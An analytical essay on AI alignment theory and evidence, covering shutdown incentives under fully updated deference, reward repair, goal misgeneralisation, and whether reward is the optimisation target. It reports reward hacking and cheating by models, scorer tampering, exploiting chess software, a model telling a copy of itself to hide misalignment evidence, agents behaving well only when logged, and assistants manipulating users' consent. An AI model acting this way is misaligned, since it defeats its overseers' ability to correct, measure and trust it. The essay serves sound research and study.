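In the off-switch game, the agent can learn what its owner wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

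Suppose an AI system thinks people have one of three goals and starts pursuing the first. Its programmers move towards the off switch, which rules out that goal and leaves the other two equally likely. Success is measured out of 100.

| Option | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Guess which goal is right and pursue it | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise between the two | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right one | 70 |
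| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 |

The last option gives the system a reason to resist shutdown even while still uncertain, because it can predict that it will learn more. Without that option, the system would shut down willingly.

Making the system believe it can't learn the right goal doesn't help. It defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the right goal, which means it can learn the goal by watching them. If it can't resolve its uncertainty, it will eventually treat the average of the goals it still considers possible as a fixed goal and act on that.

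The objection is most serious when the system would learn the wrong goal, because if it would learn the right one, staying on might serve people better than shutting down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once the AI has asked what the colour is, it has no further reason to listen to them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) likewise describes scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands.

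### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to the blog post that the paperclip example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything people really want. He argued that an AI should start with a weak prior that rules out very little, then act cautiously and ask permission as it learns. The AI can also propose to keep observing. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem, and if it isn't, the AI again has a reason to let people decide.

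He also rejected the complaint that learning values only moves the problem to the learning rule. A person can write a procedure for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number even though nobody can guess the answer. If the AI learned a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop learning when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks that with any learning rule people now know how to state, the AI would by then have settled on something far from human values. The AI would act well if the rule were perfect, but it wouldn't let anyone correct it either way, so any mistake in the rule would be permanent.

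Russell's point about proposing to observe is weaker if the owner makes mistakes. In the merger example, deferring is worth 4 if she decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time, but 6 would be possible if the agent could keep running and find out for certain whether the merger was good. Yudkowsky offers no proof of his very strong claim about every learning rule anyone can state. As Astral Codex Ten concludes, the disagreement seems to depend on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nothing can correct.

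That could happen even with a prior that includes the right goal, if the agent has the wrong model of human error. Suppose the owner's order form adds insurance by default and she doesn't notice. The agent assumes that she makes an independent mistake on one order in ten. Each insured order multiplies the odds that she wants insurance by 9, so twenty orders multiply them by about 12 billion billion. When she notices and objects, her objection divides the odds by only 9, and the agent dismisses it as a slip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in inverse reward design, whose simple error model doesn't allow for systematic mistakes by the designer.

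Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes another approach that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It presents a proof that no agent maximising the sum of a single reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of environments with an off switch and an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. It instead proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in order of priority, so that the task counts only after the safety rewards. Some philosophers give absolute prohibitions the same lexical priority. Designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly under this scheme.

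### Trying assistance games at scale

Early assistance games usually had only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a building game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see the structure to build, and the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions.

In tests on structures that weren't in the training data, the simulated person and the trained assistant together completed 79.8 per cent of the goal on average. The assistant built 27.0 per cent of the goal, and the person took 158 actions. The assistant was more effective than one trained with a carefully tuned version of a standard reinforcement learning method.

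These results show that an assistant can be useful without listing every possible goal. They are less informative about the dispute over shutdown, because a building has a definite correct design and the tests used a fixed model of the person. The approach also faces a practical obstacle to wider use. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers train most modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a network to increase a score, and that this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that future systems may combine such networks with methods that are easier to program.

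### Repairing a reward with feedback

Designers can also keep a written reward and use people's judgements to correct its mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first released in October 2025, adds a learned correction to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the method adjusts the correction to fit the answers.

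In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy rewards average speed, so the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp to keep the traffic already on the motorway moving fast. Suppose a run with a blocked ramp scores 10 and a run of ordinary human driving scores 6, but people prefer the human driving. The correction could fix the ranking by subtracting points from the first run or adding them to the second. The method is biased towards subtracting, because adding points could also reward the human drivers' mistakes. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged on pairs of runs that the proxy already ranks correctly.

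Under the paper's assumptions, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. Roughly, if the reference policy were better, the comparisons would have shown this. The reference policy would then have scored higher on the repaired reward, and training would not have settled on the trained one.

The assumptions are strong. People must compare every relevant pair of runs and judge without error how far each run falls short of the best possible decisions. Training must also find the best policy for each repaired reward. Another theorem shows that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T increases. But that theorem covers a variant with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

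Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method on tasks that included traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and tomato watering. They compared it with alternatives such as learning a reward from comparisons alone and penalising distance from the reference policy. The results for these four tasks are averages of three training runs. After two corrections, the method beat every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative and beat the reference policy on all four. It matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

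Longer training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks. On the blood glucose task, performance eventually got worse, so optimising the repaired reward hard enough could still lead away from the true goal. A computer generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiments don't test what happens when a policy learns to impress the people judging it.

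### Can any formal object stand for human values?

All these methods represent what people want as a mathematical object, either a repaired reward or a set of probabilities over possible goals. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that optimising towards such an object can't by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable, gains autonomy and meets new situations. The argument combines three philosophical claims.

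David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. Training data consists of facts about what people chose. Someone might prefer an answer on principle, on a whim or because they misunderstood it, and the data would look the same. Designers therefore have to add a moral assumption, such as that the agent should do what the owner would endorse on reflection. Spizzirri replies that this only relocates the gap between facts and what ought to happen. But an assumption can be correct even if it doesn't follow from the data, and human assistants rely on such assumptions too. Hume's point limits what designers can prove from data, but it doesn't show that the resulting system will act badly.

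Spizzirri also relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale. A utility function puts all outcomes on one scale, so it would misrepresent those values. Designers could leave some options unranked, but the system would still have to choose between them. Spizzirri thinks it could do so only by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking people every time.

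But people are in the same position. If two refund policies are fair in different ways and neither is better overall, the owner does nothing wrong by choosing either. An objective can exclude clearly worse options, leave the rest open, and require the agent to ask when the stakes are high. Berlin's view counts against a complete ranking of outcomes, but robust alignment, which Spizzirri defines as keeping the same commitments in new conditions, doesn't obviously require one.

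The most persuasive claim is that any fixed description of values will stop fitting because the system itself changes the world. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The original description doesn't distinguish these from faithful explanations, and the people rating them may not be able to either.

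This example makes it plausible that such failures will happen, but not that they will happen to every value or always do serious harm. Designers can also keep updating the description. Spizzirri says that this turns a static trap into a moving one, but a description can stay close to a moving target if designers update it fast enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updated proxies similarly depends on whether people can correct the robot fast enough. To rule out updating as a solution, Spizzirri would need to show that people must eventually fall behind.

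Finally, Spizzirri argues that each problem can be solved only if the others are solved first. Learning values from data requires people's values to converge, weighing conflicting values requires moral grounds that data can't provide, and both require the concepts to stay the same. But problems that depend on each other can sometimes be solved together. You can't find x from x + y = 10 or x − y = 2 alone, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. The problems with human values may not have such a neat solution, but their circularity doesn't prove that they can't be solved.

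Spizzirri prefers systems that develop values through interaction, but acknowledges that designers would still have to specify the training environments and criteria for success. Spizzirri also accepts that "partial and iterative specification of processes and constraints" may work in practice, which looks quite similar to repeatedly correcting a reward. The argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust an objective that designers treat as finished, but a weaker reason to reject one they keep revising.

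### When the agent influences the judge

Revising the objective depends on people's judgement, which the agent may influence. Spizzirri describes an assistant that must get users' consent before doing anything important. It builds rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would otherwise refuse. The assistant still gets consent every time, so it meets an objective that refers directly to human judgement, but the consent no longer protects the users' autonomy.

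Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that an agent that learns its values is also selecting which values it will have. It can therefore have a reason to select values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want a quick patch or a complete rewrite of her checkout. A patch is worth 10 if she wants a patch, a rewrite is worth 4 if she wants a rewrite, and the wrong job is worth 0. A neutral question reveals what she wants, while a leading question always gets the answer "a patch".

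| How the agent values the result | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever she says she wants | 7 | 10 |
| By what she wanted before it asked | 7 | 5 |

The first kind of agent gains by asking the leading question, but the second kind prefers the neutral question because it knows it would learn nothing from the answer to the leading one.

The second design works only if the agent understands how its questions affect her. If it assumes she always answers sincerely, it has no reason to ask a leading question deliberately, because it expects the same answer either way. But it might ask one by accident, for example because the leading version is shorter, and then become certain that she wants a patch. Training on her approval could also reinforce leading questions the agent didn't plan, because they lead to higher scores.

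Her preferences may also change for good reasons. Suppose she wants a patch on Monday, sees it fail, and prefers a rewrite by Friday. An agent tied to Monday's preference would ignore what she has learned, while an agent scored by Friday's preference could gain by changing her mind. The designers would want to count changes that come from better information but not from manipulation. Path-specific objectives don't make this distinction, because they remove the credit for any gain that comes through her changed opinions.

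The owner can at least check whether the agent is influencing her. She could ask a programmer who has never seen the agent's messages to rate a random sample of its repairs, then compare the programmer's ratings with her own. If her ratings rise over time while the programmer's stay the same, the agent may be getting better at persuading her instead of at repairing the checkout.

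## Does a trained system pursue the objective it was given?

The guarantees described so far concern an objective, or an agent that maximises it, so they protect the shop owner only if her agent pursues the objective she chose. Developers use an objective to score a neural network's behaviour, then adjust the network slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They can't install the objective itself, so a network that scores well throughout training may still behave quite differently in a situation that training never included.

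### Three sources of error

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the term *objective satisfaction assumption* for the common belief that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. They argue that the assumption is almost certainly false for every real system, even if the designers specify the objective perfectly.

Let L be the system's average loss, which measures how badly it does by the objective over all the situations it will meet in use. The assumption holds only if no possible function has a lower L than the trained system. The shortfall is the sum of three errors:

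L(trained system) − L(best possible function) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Suppose the shop owner trains a network to work out the total for each basket, and L is the percentage of customers' baskets it gets wrong. The best possible function gets none wrong.

- The best network of the chosen size gets 1 per cent wrong, because it is too small to represent the pricing rules exactly. The approximation error is 1 point.
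- The network that does best on the training baskets gets 4 per cent of customers' baskets wrong, because the training baskets are a limited sample. The estimation error is 3 points.
- Training stops before it finds that network, and the one it produces gets 6 per cent wrong. The optimisation error is 2 points.

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or positive, but the optimisation error can be negative. Stopping early sometimes produces a network that fits the training baskets less closely but handles real customers better. The assumption still fails in this example, because no network of that size gets fewer than 1 per cent wrong.

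However, a system can fall short of its objective without pursuing a different one. A chess program that misses the best move in one position in fifty is still playing to win, even though it violates the assumption.

Maier and colleagues argue that, by default, strong optimisation will plausibly end up working against what designers want. Since nobody can predict when this will start, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They rely on El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka's work on heavy-tailed errors, but in that work strong selection does worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on the goal. Maier and colleagues point out that an incomplete objective leaves many directions in which errors can grow. That is a good reason for concern, but our inability to measure the tail of the error distribution isn't evidence that it is heavy.

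One proposal is to limit optimisation deliberately, either by stopping training early, which increases the optimisation error, or by using a smaller network, which increases the approximation error. If the objective is flawed, a system that is further from achieving it can be safer.

### Running past the coin

Estimation error can make a system worse at its task, and it can also lead the system to learn a different rule from the intended one. Many rules fit the same training data, and the system may learn one that gives different results on other data. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate foliage with insects and so could fail on insects photographed against unusual backgrounds.

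In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The classic demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies on its way to a coin, which in training was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin.

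The reward was specified correctly, because the agent got it for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was. But in training, an agent that went to the right-hand end would have earned the same reward as one that went for the coin, and going to the end was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, presumably because the coin was often on the way. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it was looking for coins.

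More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. A little variety was enough, but the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position. In a realistic task, a huge number of features may accompany success throughout training, and designers can't vary them all.

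### Is reward a goal at all?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something that correlated with its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that designers should expect this kind of result. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general.

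In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The system later learns that the button delivers the reward. Pressing the button would make the system more likely to press it again, but that gives the system no reason to press it now, because training has only strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish. The system even has a reason not to press the button, since a system that had learned to press buttons would clear up less rubbish.

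Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets its reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have quite different goals.

Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

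If he is right, designers can stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise, because training won't produce a system that maximises it, and should instead ask which dispositions each reward will strengthen. The grader (whatever assigns the scores) then doesn't have to be flawless. Suppose it gives full marks to one worthless repair in a million. An agent that searches for whatever the grader rates highest may well find that repair, but an agent that has learned to aim for a working checkout has no reason to look for it and would treat it as a failure. The grader only has to be right about the repairs the agent tries in training, and 10,000 attempts would have a 1 per cent chance of including the worthless one.

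This is much less reassuring when flaws are easy to find. The Qwen Team's coding model tampered with the scoring system at a rate that would produce about 825 cases in 10,000 attempts, and training would reinforce any that earned a high score. An agent can therefore learn to cheat without wanting reward for its own sake.

### How often do the reward and the task come apart?

Much of the disagreement about Turner's essay is over how closely the reward matches the task in training. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore gradually favour the first approach. He thought limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which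 he called "an extremely strong condition".

Suppose the tests are right about 98 of every 100 training tasks, and in the other two only a wrong repair can pass. A very capable agent that tries to repair the bug scores 98, while one that tries to pass the tests scores 100, so training that selects for higher scores would favour the second agent. If the tests were right about all 100 tasks, both would score 100 and training would favour neither.

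Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested that human feedback would nearly always leave such a gap, because an agent could earn slightly more reward by working out which action people will rate highest. Steven Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward doesn't always determine which policy training produces, since other features of the process can favour a different one. Byrnes defended the claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, which is weaker than Turner's claim. If reward and task completion go together early in training, the agent may come to pursue either or both.

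Even if Turner is right about how reward works, the trained system may not be safe. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented that the paper already relied on the idea that reward only reinforces what a system does. The paper describes a system that has acquired a goal of its own and understands how training works. The system behaves well in training to further that goal, so each reward strengthens the goal along with the good behaviour.

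Turner later limited his essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. The forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Turner also said he hadn't analysed systems that start as language models. This gap is important because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, tests and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen reasoning about rewards that the rubbish-collecting system never had.

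To decide between these views, researchers would have to offer a system a clear choice between completing a task and getting the reward. Most evidence about language models is less direct. A model that cheats on a test may be seeking reward, or it may have learned to make tests pass.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer. The reward was a weighted sum of the numbers of citations (weight 1), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each compared with the model's average before training and capped. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. They recorded whether the answers were correct but did not reward correctness.

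They then tested the model on 320 new questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it did answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The true reward counts a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. The drop in correct answers is better evidence of the damage than the gap between the two rewards, because the original model's true reward was only about 0.10, with 50 per cent of the test questions right and about 40 per cent wrong.

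Nearly all of that drop came from missing answers. The model was instructed to put its answer last, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit, and by the end of training most responses reached it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just ran out of room. They also present a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward, but it mainly shows that the reward doesn't penalise leaving out the answer. With enough room, an equally long response that ended with an answer would score the same.

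The study covers one model and one training run, and the 65.7 per cent is based on only about 35 answers. It is still a clear case of a failed validity condition. The model produced exactly what the reward favoured, so it didn't depart from its objective. The reward was a poor guide to correctness from the start, so this is closer to paying a programmer by the line of code than to decoupling.

A small reward for correctness might not fix the problem. A bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1 for style, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. The reward for correctness would therefore have to be more than about 2 points before a short correct response could compete with a long, evasive one.

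Sahoo and Shenk also had difficulty detecting the problem. One of their warning scores depended mostly on length, so it rose towards its maximum along with the reward and stopped being informative. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All twelve case names in one sample passed, but only a search of a legal database could establish whether the cases existed.

### What counts as success when a model cheats?

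The research organisation METR (2026) had difficulty measuring the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

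METR's estimate in June 2026 depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model can do about a day and a half of a person's work if cheating counts as failure, and nearly seven working weeks' worth if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative.

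The estimates show that a score can't be interpreted without knowing how the model got it. They don't separate violations of measurement conditions from violations of conduct conditions, because the definition covers both. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

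Maier and colleagues describe a similar conduct failure. When earlier reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were told to beat a chess program, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once they inferred that they couldn't win legally.

Agents can also attack the integrity of the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

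In its June evaluation, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

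### Does cheating in training spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might become less honest elsewhere. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say recent evidence points to apparently harmless shortcuts generalising into deception and attempts to game oversight. They suggest that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then looks for ways to satisfy the evaluator instead of doing the task.

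If they are right, the three pursuit conditions aren't independent in training. The shop's agent might first learn to recognise the twenty test baskets, which breaks a validity condition, and later mislead the owner about its work, which breaks a conduct condition. Better tests would then help protect honesty as well as accuracy. But this is only a possible explanation of the pattern, and researchers would need other experiments to establish how often one kind of failure leads to another.

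Developers can also try to change what a model learns from cheating. In *inoculation prompting*, they ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out when the model is in use. For example, the training prompt might tell the shop's agent that it only needs to make these particular tests pass. If the agent then writes code that checks for the test baskets, it is following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to teach it to disregard what people ask for.

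In concurrent work cited in Anthropic's 2025 post on inoculation prompting, Azarbal and colleagues found that the method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues, also cited there, found that it could prevent a model from becoming misaligned more broadly. But Anthropic reports that it can be hard to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

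These results support part of Turner's argument. Two models can get the same reward for the same behaviour but learn different things from it, depending on what their prompts asked for. Designers therefore can't predict from the reward function alone what a model will learn.

### From a perfect score to a trained agent

Suppose the shop owner has a perfect specification. Her tests reject every wrong repair, no agent can alter the scorer, and every use of someone else's password is logged and sets the score to 0, so only an honest, complete repair can get full marks.

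A guarantee about how an objective is specified does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue it. For example, one agent might learn never to use other people's passwords, while another learns never to use them when a log is running. Because every training run is logged, both agents get full marks, and the difference appears only when one of them works somewhere without a log.

The remedy that worked in CoinRun is harder to apply here. The researchers could move the coin because the game still registered when the agent reached it. Including runs without a log wouldn't help the owner, because she couldn't penalise a break-in. She can hide the log, but this works only if the agent can't tell when somebody is watching. Hiding the log may be difficult, because METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

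Some protections don't depend on what the agent has learned because they operate while it is in use. If Lean's kernel checks every proof before anyone relies on it, a prover that has learned to cheat still can't get a false proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug. An agent can't use a password that the owner has deleted, whatever its training inclines it to do. The owner can also run her tests on every repair before it goes live.

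These protections cover only what she can check or prevent at the time. If she asks the agent whether it noticed other problems with the checkout, she may be unable to verify its answer. She can test its honesty beforehand by planting problems and seeing whether it reports them, but an agent that recognises the planted problems may report those and keep quiet about others.
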